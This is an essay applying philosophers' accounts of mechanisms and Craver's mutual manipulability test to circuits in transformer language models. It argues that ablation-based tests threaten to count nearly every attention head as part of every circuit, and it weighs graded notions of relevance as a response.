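# Graded relevance and the boundaries of circuits in neural networks

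## Mechanisms, circuits and what counts as a part

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by describing the system's working parts, what each of them does, and how they fit together. Biologists use this kind of explanation to show how a cell makes protein or how a nerve cell fires. Some researchers now explain artificial neural networks in the same way. They pick one behaviour of a trained network, look for the internal parts that produce it, and call the set of parts they find a circuit.

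Philosophers of science hold that a mechanistic explanation should include all the parts that matter to the behaviour and only those. The best-known test of whether a part matters is to change it and see whether the behaviour of the whole changes. In a large neural network, changing almost any part changes the behaviour, though usually only very slightly. One response is to accept that nearly the whole network belongs to every circuit. Another is to treat relevance as a matter of degree, which requires deciding how relevant a part must be to count as part of the circuit. Both responses depend on what philosophers mean by a mechanism and on how experimenters take a network apart.

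### Mechanisms and what they are for

Philosophers proposed many definitions of "mechanism" in the 1990s and 2000s, and most in the field have since settled on a minimal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) says that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, through their organisation, are responsible for that phenomenon. Every mechanism is a mechanism for something, a truism that philosophers sometimes call Glennan's Law after Stuart Glennan. The phenomenon is the behaviour that someone wants to explain, and it determines the mechanism's boundaries.

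Which parts of the eye are relevant depends on what is being explained. Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, points out that the rods and cones, with their pigments, turn light into nerve signals, while the lens system only adjusts the light on its way in. Someone explaining how the eye receives light at all can leave out the lens, but someone explaining sharp vision can't.

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich discuss how the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when touched on the head. Two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, turn the touch into an electrical signal. The signal passes through intervening networks of neurons to the motor neurons VA and DA, which drive the muscles, and chemical messengers such as glutamate carry it from cell to cell. Many other things inside the worm contribute nothing to this response. On this view,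 there are mechanisms for the various things the worm does, but no mechanism of the worm as a whole, or even of its nervous system.

There are two ways to explain the worm's retreat. We can explain why it backed away just then by giving the cause, which is the tap on the head. A longer answer might go back to the worm's development or its evolution. We can also explain what its backing away consists in by describing the neurons, the muscles and their activities. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the first kind of explanation etiological and the second constitutive. The tap can cause the retreat because it comes before the retreat and is separate from it. The firing of ALML is a stage of the retreat, and a stage of a process doesn't cause the process that contains it. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a behaviour and the parts and activities that make it up.

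The same two questions arise when a language model completes a sentence with the name "Mary". The prompt and, earlier, the training data caused that output. The constitutive question is which parts of the network computed it, and a circuit is a proposed answer.

### Craver's test for a relevant part

Carl Craver proposed the standard test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) and called it mutual manipulability. Let S be the whole system and ψ what it does, and let X be something inside it and φ what X does. In the worm's case S is the worm, ψ is backing away, X is the neuron ALML and φ is firing. X's φ-ing is relevant to S's ψ-ing if three conditions hold:

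1. X is a part of S.
2. Under the conditions that the request for explanation is about, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
3. Under those same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

The first condition is weak. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, spells it out as containment, meaning that the part's activity occurs within the space and time that the whole's activity takes up. By that standard, a mouse's digestion is part of its navigating a maze, so the other two conditions have to rule out such cases. Experimenters check the second from the bottom up, by silencing ALML and seeing whether a tapped worm still retreats, or by driving ALML with a current and seeing whether an untouched worm retreats. They check the third from the top down, by tapping the worm and recording from ALML. Craver also required each manipulation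 to be an "ideal intervention", a term from James Woodward's theory of causation, which means roughly that the manipulation may affect the outcome only through the thing it targets.

Craver built the test to separate a mechanism's components from mere correlates, sterile effects and background conditions, a list that Baumgartner and Casini (2025) quote in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. A mere correlate changes along with the behaviour but contributes nothing to it. A sterile effect is a correlate that the mechanism produces as a by-product. Craver's example is the rise in blood flow in the brain during a mental task. The task causes the rise, but a person whose blood flow is kept from rising can still do the task. A background condition is something the behaviour needs but that nobody would count as part of its mechanism. Krickel's example is gravity. Altering its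 influence on the brain would alter how someone performs a memory task, but nothing the person does during the task alters gravity.

Blood flow and gravity each pass one of the two manipulation conditions and fail the other. In his fullest statement of the test, Craver says that passing both conditions is enough to establish relevance and failing both is enough to establish irrelevance, which leaves it unclear what follows from passing only one. Craver and colleagues reply that the part's status is then indeterminate, because Craver only ever offered a sufficient condition. Baumgartner and Casini answer that Craver's book rules out blood flow precisely because it fails the bottom-up condition, so the test must also serve there as a necessary condition. Baumgartner and Casini have the stronger argument about how the test is used. If a part that passes only one condition is undecided, then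 so are blood flow and gravity, and the test no longer excludes the things Craver designed it to exclude.

A second dispute concerns the third condition. Nobody can change the worm's retreat as a whole without thereby changing some of the activities that make it up, so an ideal intervention on the whole with respect to its parts looks impossible. Craver, Glennan and Povich accept the difficulty and redescribe the experiments. They treat the behaviour as a process with a start (the tap) and an end (the backward movement), and they count a part as relevant when it lies causally between the two. Three experimental results now replace the two manipulations:

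- If the experimenter taps the worm while blocking ALML, the retreat changes or fails to happen.
- If the experimenter stimulates ALML, the retreat happens.
- If the experimenter taps the worm and it retreats, ALML turns out to have fired.

They add a matching requirement that the neuron's activity be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, across the experiments. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter produces a retreat by driving that neuron at a steady 80 pulses a second. The two results concern different activities, so together they don't make a case for relevance. They drop the parthood condition from this version as superfluous.

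Defenders of the revised test offer it only as a sufficient condition for being a part, and they give examples of parts that fail it. A person has two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one may show no effect even though both normally do the work. A bicycle is useless without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn, but nobody can propel a bicycle by stimulating the bracket. Baumgartner and Casini object that a test of this form leaves open whether anything that fails it is a part. This is a serious gap for circuits, because proposing a circuit is partly a claim that the rest of the network lies outside it, and a test that can only show that something is a part can't support that claim.

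### From worms to networks

Two groups of philosophers have argued that this framework fits artificial networks. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers study a complex trained network much as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into sub-functions, assigning those to particular pieces of the network, and then trying to rebuild the behaviour from the pieces. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team traced a curve-detecting circuit through five early layers and some 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The circuit formed during training, and no programmer had specified it. To check their account, the team set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the structure they believed they had found, and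 it responded to images much as the original did.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the "mechanistic" in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for circuits, should carry the philosophers' technical sense. They also deny that a network has a single correct division into parts. Researchers can divide it more or less finely, and the best division depends on their purpose, such as controlling the outputs or detecting deception. That seems right, but researchers who have settled on a purpose and a division still have to say which of the resulting parts belong to the mechanism and which don't.

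For the networks behind today's language models, the usual division runs as follows. These networks are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Layer after layer then adds to those lists. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), a block of simple artificial neurons that works on each token separately. No head or MLP layer overwrites what came before. Each one adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream, and takes its input from the total as it stands at that point. At the end, leaving aside some constant terms, the stream is just a sum:

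$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{input}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m_\ell$$

where $a_h$ is what head $h$ added and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP layer in layer $\ell$ added. A last step converts this sum into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

This makes it natural to draw the network as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP layers, plus one node for the input and one for the output. Whatever a node adds to the stream is available to every later node, so an edge runs from each node to all later ones. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers often use for this kind of work, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. That makes 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, or 158 nodes with the input and output, and 11,611 edges. Many researchers use a finer graph that gives each head three separate inputs, two for where the head attends and one for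 what it carries over. The same model then has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour.

Interpretability researchers often call every head and MLP layer a "component". In Craver's sense, a head is a component only if it belongs to the mechanism for the behaviour in question, and otherwise it is merely a part.

### One behaviour and how to measure it

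A standard example of such a behaviour is the indirect-object task, which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in 2022. The model receives the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply the next word, "Mary". Both names appear in the text, so the model has to choose between them, and choosing the one that occurs only once gives the right answer. Experimenters can produce many such sentences with known answers by changing the names, the place and the object.

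Researchers commonly measure the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Here it is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A difference of 0 means the model assigns the two names equal probability. A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about twenty times as likely as "John", since the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^3$.

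The choice of measure also determines which phenomenon is being explained. Suppose that one head responds to sentences that call for a name by raising the score of every name equally, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" stays the same. The head is relevant if the phenomenon is that the model supplies a name, but not if it is that the model chooses "Mary" over "John". So one can't say whether the head is relevant before choosing a measure, just as one can't say whether the lens is relevant before specifying what the eye is supposed to do.

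The basic experiment on a part is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces the part's activity with an uninformative value and runs the rest of the network as usual. The crudest replacement is zero. A gentler one is the part's average activity over many sentences, or its activity on a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anne gave a drink to", where no name repeats and so nothing singles out Mary. Because every node's input is a sum, an experimenter can also ablate a single edge by replacing one node's contribution to the input of one later node and leaving it unchanged everywhere else.

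Effect size is how much an intervention changes the chosen measure. If the logit difference is 3.0 in the intact model and 2.4 with a certain head ablated, the head's effect size is 0.6, and the odds in favour of "Mary" fall from about 20 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The effect size is negative if the head made the right answer less likely.

Ablation corresponds closely to blocking the worm's neuron, and it checks Craver's second condition from the inhibitory side. For the top-down check, researchers change the sentence, for instance so that Mary gives the drink and "John" becomes the right answer, and record which heads change their activity. The matching requirement also applies here, and it is a reason to be wary of replacing a head's activity with zero. If the head never outputs anything close to zero on real text, the experiment shows how the network behaves in a state it never enters. An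 average, or a value taken from a similar sentence, usually stays closer to the head's normal range.

Craver's second condition requires only that some change to the part make some change to the whole. An experimenter watching a worm can often answer that with a yes or a no, but an ablation in a neural network gives a number, which may be 0.6 for one attention head and 0.01 for the next. That number is seldom exactly zero in a graph where every node feeds every later one.

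## Why the test threatens to admit the whole network

An experimenter who applied Craver's test literally to a trained network would have to conclude that nearly all of the network belongs to every mechanism in it. The argument for this, which I will call the over-inclusion argument, runs as follows:

1. A part is a component if some change to its activity changes the behaviour and some change to the behaviour changes its activity. Neither change has to reach any particular size.
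2. In a densely connected network, ablating almost any part changes the output a little.
3. Changing the input changes the activity of almost every part.
4. So almost every part is a component of the mechanism for almost every behaviour.

If that is right, there is little point in looking for circuits. An explanation of why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" would include all 144 heads and all 12 MLP layers, and so would an explanation of anything else the model does.

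It helps to have a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose that a network has ten parts, and that on the sentence about Mary and John each part adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the others do:

$$1.6 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 4.0$$

Ablating a part removes its contribution, so each part's effect size equals its contribution. Ablating the largest part lowers the logit difference to 2.4 and the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 55 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Ablating the smallest part lowers the logit difference to 3.98, and the odds are still better than 53 to 1. Nobody reading the output would notice that change, but Craver's bottom-up condition sets no minimum effect size, so all ten parts pass.

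Single ablations don't separate the parts that contribute most from the rest. They admit all ten parts of the network if the behaviour comes in degrees, and none if the behaviour is choosing "Mary", which the network either does or doesn't do. Craver and colleagues note that many experiments on mechanisms involve variables with just two values, on and off. On that description, a drop of 0.02 doesn't stop the behaviour, but neither does removing the largest part, which leaves "Mary" ahead by 2.4. Removing the largest three still leaves it ahead by 0.8. Since every contribution is positive, "Mary" stays ahead until the last part is removed.

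### Where the small effects come from

Real networks are not simple sums, and their small effects have several sources. The main one is the residual stream, which carries any change an ablation makes in the first layer to every later layer. Attention spreads the change further. A softmax sets how much weight a head gives each earlier token. It exponentiates a list of scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head therefore gives at least a little weight to every token it has access to.

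Normalisation produces effects even where a part's output has nothing to do with the choice. Before GPT-2 converts the stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. Leaving constant terms aside, the logit difference is

$$\frac{d \cdot x_{\text{final}}}{\sigma(x_{\text{final}})}$$

where $d$ is the direction in the stream that separates "Mary" from "John" and $\sigma$ is the size. Suppose that a head's output lies at right angles to $d$ and to everything else in the stream, and that it accounts for 1% of the stream's squared size. Removing it leaves the top of the fraction alone and shrinks the bottom by half a per cent, so a logit difference of 4.00 becomes 4.02. The head has an effect size of −0.02 on a choice to which it contributes nothing. The same kind of division happens before every head and every MLP layer.

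The softmax at the output matters only for some measures. It turns logits into probabilities, so a head that only raises the logit for "milk" lowers the probability of "Mary" but doesn't change the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John". Measuring the logit difference therefore avoids this incidental effect, but not the ones that come through the residual stream and the normalisation.

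Some parts do have an effect of exactly zero, and how many there are depends on how one divides the network. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) treat each token's state at each layer as a separate node and give each head a separate edge for every pair of tokens it connects. For a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. In such a graph, an earlier token's state after the last layer has no route to the prediction of the next word, so ablating it has no effect.

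Many more ablations have no effect when the network is divided into sparse features instead of heads and MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, most of which are at zero for any one token. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in GPT-2 small that responds to words ending in "-self". Its value is 1.35 at "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry", and 0 when "him" replaces that word. Setting a feature to zero when it is already at zero changes nothing. So the premise that almost any ablation moves the output is sound for heads and MLP layers but much weaker for sparse features. It still partly holds for them, because the features never reproduce the original activity exactly, and the leftover error is itself a dense part that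 later layers take in.

Biologists can often ignore small effects because their results vary between trials. A worm doesn't retreat in quite the same way twice, and a difference smaller than the ordinary variation gives no evidence that the part being tested did anything. Networks don't have this variation. Yin and colleagues point out that the same prompt run twice produces identical activations. A change of 0.001 in the logit difference is therefore a repeatable effect of whatever the experimenter ablated. Rounding error limits how small an effect can be detected, but that limit is far below 0.001.

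An experimenter could still compare a head's average effect with its variation between sentences. But the uncertainty in that average shrinks as the experimenter runs more sentences. Suppose a head's effect averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between sentences. Over 100 sentences, the standard error of the average is 0.02, which is too large to distinguish the effect from zero. Over 10,000 sentences it is 0.002, and the effect is five standard errors from zero. A significance test would admit the head only in the larger experiment, although the network is the same in both.

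### How measured effects are spread

Measured effects don't fall into two groups, a few large ones and many negligible ones. If they did, the over-inclusion argument would have little practical importance, because it would be obvious where the mechanism ended.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) mean-ablated every head of a language model, one at a time. It measured the score gap between an answer that fitted a name in the prompt and one that fitted a description, and this gap averaged 7.5 logits over 80 test items. The ten heads with the largest effects accounted for 29% of the total positive effect and the top twenty for 44%, so more than half came from the remaining heads. Some heads worked against the name-based answer, and layer 16 was among the layers with the largest totals in both directions. In the ten-part network, by contrast, three parts supply 80% of the logit difference and none reduces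 it.

It is also simple in that the effects of its parts just add up. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that removing four attention edges together destroyed about two-thirds of the effect under study, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.47. An edge that looks negligible on its own may matter a lot once others are removed, so a small individual effect is not a safe reason for leaving a part out.

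Kervadec and colleagues measured how little of a network is enough to reproduce its output. They took ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and worked backwards from the final state. At each step they added the edge that supplied the largest share of what flowed into its node, and they set all the other edges to zero. About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the model's most probable next word. About 1% recovered 40 to 60% of the probability that the model spreads over all possible words. After that, each added edge brought only a small gain, and getting much closer to the model's full distribution took roughly ten times as many edges.

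The edges were chosen by size because finding the best subset of a graph this large is infeasible, so a better choice might need fewer. A tiny part of the network still yields the main answer, which is encouraging for anyone who looks for circuits. But the gains from adding edges taper off gradually, with no clear point where the remaining edges stop contributing.

Only Yin and colleagues report anything close to a clear cutoff. They fitted a linear classifier that predicts, from 32,768 sparse features in the last layer of GPT-2 small, whether an English sentence is grammatical. Of the learned weights, 82.2% were below 0.01 in absolute size, 83.3% below 0.10 and 86% below 0.41, while the five largest ranged from 10.5 to 12.3. Only 1.1% of the weights lie between 0.01 and 0.10, so that range looks like a natural place for a cutoff.

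However, the fitting procedure probably created most of that gap. It penalizes the total size of the weights, which removes weak connections whether they are spurious or, in their words, "genuine but small". When they made the penalty five times stronger, the total weight fell by about four-fifths, but accuracy on new sentences fell only from 72.8% to 72.5%. The weights also come from a separate classifier, not from ablating the features, so they are weak evidence about how ablation effects are spread.

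### Changing the input and changing the behaviour

The top-down half of the test was supposed to exclude things like gravity, which a memory task needs but doesn't alter. It can exclude many of a worm's cells, which carry on as before when something taps the worm's head, but it excludes almost nothing in a network. If an experimenter replaces the second "John" in the test sentence with "Mary", every head receives something different from that token onwards. Activity at earlier tokens stays the same, because information in GPT-2 flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, but a head works on all the tokens and passes the test if its activity differs at any of them. Only things that are the same for every input fail, chiefly the weights and the constant terms.

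Baumgartner and Casini deny that this kind of experiment manipulates the phenomenon, because tapping the worm only supplies an input. The phenomenon is the way the backward movement depends on the tap, and changing that would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* similarly says that researchers should train a model until it can no longer pick the right name, then check whether the heads that copy the name have lost the structure that let them do it. It adds that interpretability researchers rarely try this.

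It would be a better experiment, but I doubt it would weaken the over-inclusion argument much. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every parameter whose adjustment would improve the training score, and in a dense network that means nearly every parameter. Training would therefore change nearly every head, most of them slightly. The heads that changed most would be good candidates for the circuit, but picking them out means comparing the sizes of the changes, and size is not part of Craver's condition.

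Mechanistic Validity also warns that ablation is instantaneous, so the network has no chance to adjust. Some of the damage may reflect that, and brief retraining after each ablation would probably erase many of the small effects. It would also erase some large ones, wherever other parts could learn to take over. Retraining therefore tests whether the network could learn to do without a part, rather than what the part does now.

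### Whether failing the test excludes a part

Another possible escape is the claim of Craver and colleagues that mutual manipulability was only ever a sufficient condition. Baumgartner and Casini take it to be a necessary one as well, and Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, state the test with an explicit "if and only if". The revised test of 2021, called matched interlevel experiments, has no clause about irrelevance at all. The three versions classify a part as follows:

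| Result for a part | 2007 test, sufficient-only reading | 2007 test, "if and only if" reading | 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both halves | Component | Component | Component, if the matching condition holds too |
| Passes one half | Undecided | Not a component | Undecided |
| Passes neither half | Not a component | Not a component | Undecided |

The over-inclusion argument depends only on parts that pass both halves of the 2007 test, and the two readings of the test agree about those parts. The sufficient-only reading therefore does not block the argument. It does avoid a different absurd result, that a kidney plays no part in regulating the blood because removing it shows no effect.

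If the test is merely sufficient, passing it can bring a part in, but failing one half of it never rules a part out. On the 2021 version, even failing the whole test doesn't. Baumgartner and Wilutzky describe the effect on the debate over whether thinking extends beyond the brain. Those who think it does could use such a test to count eye movements as part of thinking whenever these passed, but their opponents could never use it to exclude anything.

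One can resist the conclusion only by denying that passing both halves of the test is enough. Baumgartner and Casini reject Craver's test because they think it demands impossible interventions. On their own theory, a component belongs to a minimal set of the phenomenon's parts such that every cause of a change in the behaviour also changes at least one member of the set, however many further causes one takes into account. The set is minimal in that dropping any member would break this link.

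Their theory also admits the small parts. In the ten-part network, something that altered only the part contributing 0.02 would change the logit difference and leave the other nine parts alone. A set without that part would miss this cause, so the set must include it. The same reasoning applies to each of the other parts, so the minimal set is all ten. Their minimality clause removes redundant parts, but it doesn't remove parts for having small effects.

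### Matched experiments

The 2021 test looks more demanding, since a part has to pass three experiments and meet a matching condition. The matching condition filters out some bad evidence. Craver and colleagues give the example of an experimenter brushing a worm's head with a hair. Brushing makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and forcing ALML to fire very fast can kill it, but no amount of brushing will. Because the firing rates in the two experiments don't overlap, the experiments together are no evidence that brushing kills neurons by way of ALML's firing.

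The same mistake is easy to make in a network. A feature that responds to words for hunger would normally be zero throughout the sentence about Mary and John. An experimenter could force it to a high value, see the logit difference change and count that as a success. The matching condition rules out that result, because the feature never takes such a value while the model is choosing between the names. The condition also counts against zeroing a head. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that zeroing inflates a head's apparent importance.

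Even an ablation that satisfies the matching condition changes the output. If the experimenter replaces a head's activity with its activity on a similar sentence, the values stay within the head's normal range, but the logit difference may still shift by 0.01 or 0.02. The condition limits which interventions count but sets no minimum size for their effects.

The stimulation experiment, in which driving a part has to bring about the behaviour's end state, doesn't help set the circuit's boundary either. Suppose an experimenter switches on one part of the ten-part network and leaves the rest off. Every part, even the one that contributes 0.02, passes if the end state is that "Mary" has the higher logit, but none passes if the end state is a logit difference of 4.0.

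The idea behind the 2021 test is that a component lies causally between the input and the output, but this rules out very little in a network. Like much interpretability research, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats a network as a complete causal graph from inputs to outputs in which every part is a mediator.

Baumgartner and Casini object that a path can exist without carrying any influence from one end to the other. Their example is finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Hair grows when testosterone falls below a certain level, but if the drug can't lower it that far, the drug never makes hair grow. A stricter test is to block every other path, change the input and see whether the output still changes. Experimenters can do this more cleanly in a network than in an animal, by freezing every other node at its value for one sentence and letting a single head respond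 to a different sentence.

This stricter test admits most heads too. It would exclude a head whose influence died out at some threshold along the way, but little influence dies out completely in GPT-2, because its artificial neurons respond along a smooth curve and the stream carries each head's output forward to the end.

### The beating heart

One of Craver's cases looks like a precedent for leaving things out of a mechanism even when the behaviour needs them. An experimenter shows someone the first letters of a word, such as "mot", and asks for a whole word. The person couldn't answer without a beating heart. Yet nobody would include the heart in the mechanism for completing word stems, and Craver's 2007 book treats it as a background condition. If the heart can be left out even though the task is impossible without it, perhaps most of a network can be left out even though it makes a small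 difference.

Craver's test excludes the heart because the task barely affects it. The heart beats much the same whether the person answers "motor" or "motel", so although it passes the bottom-up half of the test, it fails the top-down half. (This requires the "if and only if" reading, since the other reading leaves the heart undecided.) Parts of a network, however, almost never fail the top-down half.

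Kervadec and colleagues found a small core of mostly early-layer parts that their method selected again and again for different inputs. In one 14-billion-parameter model, a fifth of the parts accounted for 80% of all the edges selected at that size. This core may be the closest thing a network has to a heart, since it supports most predictions, as the heart supports most of what a person does. But its activity changes with every new sentence, so the reason for leaving out the heart doesn't apply to it.

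The constant part of each head's output does behave like the heart, and mean ablation already treats it as background. A mean-ablated head still adds the same average vector to the stream, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* describes, and loses only what varies with the input. This helps, but it divides each head's output into two parts rather than separating the heads that are components from those that aren't. The division also depends on which sentences the experimenter averages over. A head's response to giving becomes part of the constant if somebody gives something to somebody in every sentence, but counts as signal if the average is taken over ordinary text.

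The 2021 account makes the heart harder to exclude. Craver and colleagues now accept that some standing conditions are components, such as a bicycle's bottom bracket, which stays as it is while the rider pedals. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this brings an "explosion" of components, since gravity, oxygen and a moderate temperature are standing conditions for nearly everything. They suggest that the natural repair is to admit only standing conditions that are proper parts of the thing whose behaviour is being explained. This would include the bracket and exclude gravity, but it would also include the heart, which is a proper part of the person completing the word, and it would not exclude any head in a network.

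Another reason to leave out the heart is that it controls the behaviour only coarsely. Stopping it would stop the person from answering, but no change in how it beats would turn "motor" into "motel". Craver's two conditions don't measure how finely a part controls the behaviour.

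## Can being part of a mechanism be a matter of degree?

The over-inclusion argument treats all the parts that pass Craver's test alike. An obvious reply is that most of a network is only very slightly relevant to a given behaviour. That could mean four things, and whether a part with a small effect belongs to the mechanism depends on which one is meant.

### Four meanings of graded relevance

Membership in a mechanism might come in degrees. A hill at the edge of the Alps belongs to the range less clearly than Mont Blanc does, and perhaps an attention head can likewise be somewhat part of a mechanism.

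Alternatively, a component's relevance to a mechanism might come in degrees while its membership is all or nothing. Children's heights vary continuously, but a child either meets a fairground ride's minimum height or doesn't.

On another view, every part that makes any difference to a mechanism is a full member of it, and members differ only in importance. A triangle player belongs to an orchestra as fully as the lead violinist does, even though the lead violinist matters more to the performance.

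Alternatively, each part may be either in the mechanism or out of it, and only the evidence for its membership may be stronger or weaker. Historians can likewise be unsure whether someone attended a meeting, even though the person either attended or didn't.

The ten-part network from the over-inclusion argument shows how these claims differ. The part that contributes most adds 1.6 to a logit difference of 4.0 (40%), and the part that contributes least adds 0.02 (0.5%).

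| Reading | The part with a 0.5% effect | Number of components |
|---|---|---|
| Membership is graded | A component to a very small degree | No whole-number answer |
| Relevance is graded, membership starts at a cutoff | Out at a cutoff of 3%, in at 0.1% | Five at 3%, ten at 0.1% |
| Membership is all-or-nothing, importance is graded | A full component, with an eightieth of the largest part's importance | Ten |
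| Only the evidence is graded | In or out, whether or not anyone can tell | A definite number, perhaps unknown |

The evidence reading suits animals better than networks, because an experimenter may reasonably doubt that a 0.5% change in a worm's variable behaviour is real. In the ten-part network, the experimenter knows the figure exactly and still has to decide whether to count the part. Uncertainty returns when researchers estimate an average over many inputs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), the work needed to check a claim about a circuit grew roughly with the inverse square of the gap that the check had to resolve, so a gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much work. More checking makes the estimates more precise, but it doesn't show how large an effect a part must have to count.

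Graded membership is hard to distinguish from a list of effect sizes. If a head is a component to degree 0.005 because it supplies 0.5% of the logit difference, the degree only restates the percentage. Effect sizes also make poor degrees of membership, because a head that lowers the logit difference would have a negative degree, and where parts interact, the degrees may not add up to the total effect.

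Philosophers of mechanism mostly treat membership as all-or-nothing. According to Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, they agree that a mechanism consists of all and only the components relevant to its phenomenon. Kaiser adds another yes-or-no condition, that a component must act at least once while the mechanism runs. Craver and colleagues allow that the input may act on the output "partly or wholly" through a given part, so parts can differ in how much of the effect they carry, but a part either lies causally between the two or doesn't. They do allow degrees in how far a mechanism is housed in a single object. The mechanism of a worm's retreat sits mostly inside the worm, whereas the erosion of a riverbank isn't the activity of any one object. But this concerns what surrounds the parts, not how relevant each part is.

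On this view, the part with the 0.5% effect is a full component of little importance, and the mechanism contains nearly the whole network. Anyone who wants to leave the part out needs a cutoff and a reason for choosing that cutoff over another.

### Boundaries where interaction is weak

An older idea seems to supply that reason. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon observed that many complex systems are what he called nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. For example, two employees in the same department usually deal with each other more than two from different departments, and the forces between molecules are weaker than the forces within them.

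His main example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and each room contains cubicles separated by thin partitions that insulate poorly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it responds only to their overall state.

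Simon put this into a table whose entries, $r_{ij}$, give the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference between them. When the cubicles are sorted by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. The entries outside the blocks are all smaller than some small $\varepsilon$.

The number $\varepsilon$ is itself a cutoff, but its exact value makes little difference here. If the rate is 1 between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 through a room wall, any cutoff between those figures gives the same rooms. The choice would matter only if the rates ran smoothly from 1 down to 0.01.

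The philosopher John Haugeland developed a related idea, which is set out in the philosophy blog post *Haugeland on Systems*. He defines a component as a relatively self-contained portion of a system that interacts with other portions only through interfaces, which are points of contact where the interactions are well defined, reliable and relatively simple. A resistor fits this definition well because any other resistor of the same value could replace it. According to the post, the definitions suit some electronic systems better than some biological ones. William Wimsatt also took up Simon's idea, but argued that in some systems different theoretical perspectives divide the same thing into parts whose boundaries don't coincide.

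A transformer's wiring has no equivalent of the walls between rooms. In GPT-2 small, edges join 11,611 of the 12,403 pairs of nodes. The other 792 are pairs of heads in the same layer, which run in parallel and so can't feed each other. Any groups would have to come from the strengths of the edges. Simon's account of rooms settling at different speeds doesn't carry over either, because heat flows back and forth until the building's temperature settles, while a transformer runs through its layers once.

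Haugeland's definitions fit somewhat better. Heads affect one another through the residual stream, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes as a shared communication channel, and each head reads from it and writes to it in a fixed way. This is equally true of every head, so although it gives a reason to treat heads as the units of the network, it doesn't determine which of them belong to the mechanism for choosing "Mary". Kaiser makes the same distinction in biology, saying that strength of interaction may help to decide what belongs to a population or an ecosystem but that biologists don't use it to pick out the components of a mechanism.

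### Kaiser's objections, applied to a network

Kaiser also objects to strength as a criterion because strengths are hard to measure and compare. The criterion seems to need a cutoff, which will depend on what researchers want. And, as Craver had argued, it can't exclude background conditions or sterile effects.

In a neural network, measuring how much each connection matters is easier than deciding which connections form a circuit. *FlyHack* (2026) ablated every connection, one at a time, in models of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of a real fly's neurons. To test whether the strongest connections made up a circuit, it kept only the top-ranked ones, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the model still detected the direction of moving stripes in at least six of eight clips. When connections were ranked by their exact effects, the models needed a median of 320 of the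 604 to pass. The ranking gave no compact circuit because it doesn't describe how connections act together.

Strengths are still hard to compare, because the figures depend on how the experimenter ablates. A greedy search, which builds a set one connection at a time, found no adequate set of 60 or fewer connections in any of the ten models when ablated connections were set to zero. When each was instead set to its average activity on the same clip, the search usually succeeded, with a median of 4.5 connections. However, only 3 of the 16 successful sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The averages had leaked information about the clip, so the small sets were not circuits.

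Strength also depends on how the network is divided into components, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* notes that researchers still disagree about what counts as a component. In the ten-part network, the four smallest parts contribute 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Measured separately, all four would fall below a 3% cutoff. An experimenter who treated them as a single part would find an effect of 0.20, or 5%, and would include all four under the same cutoff.

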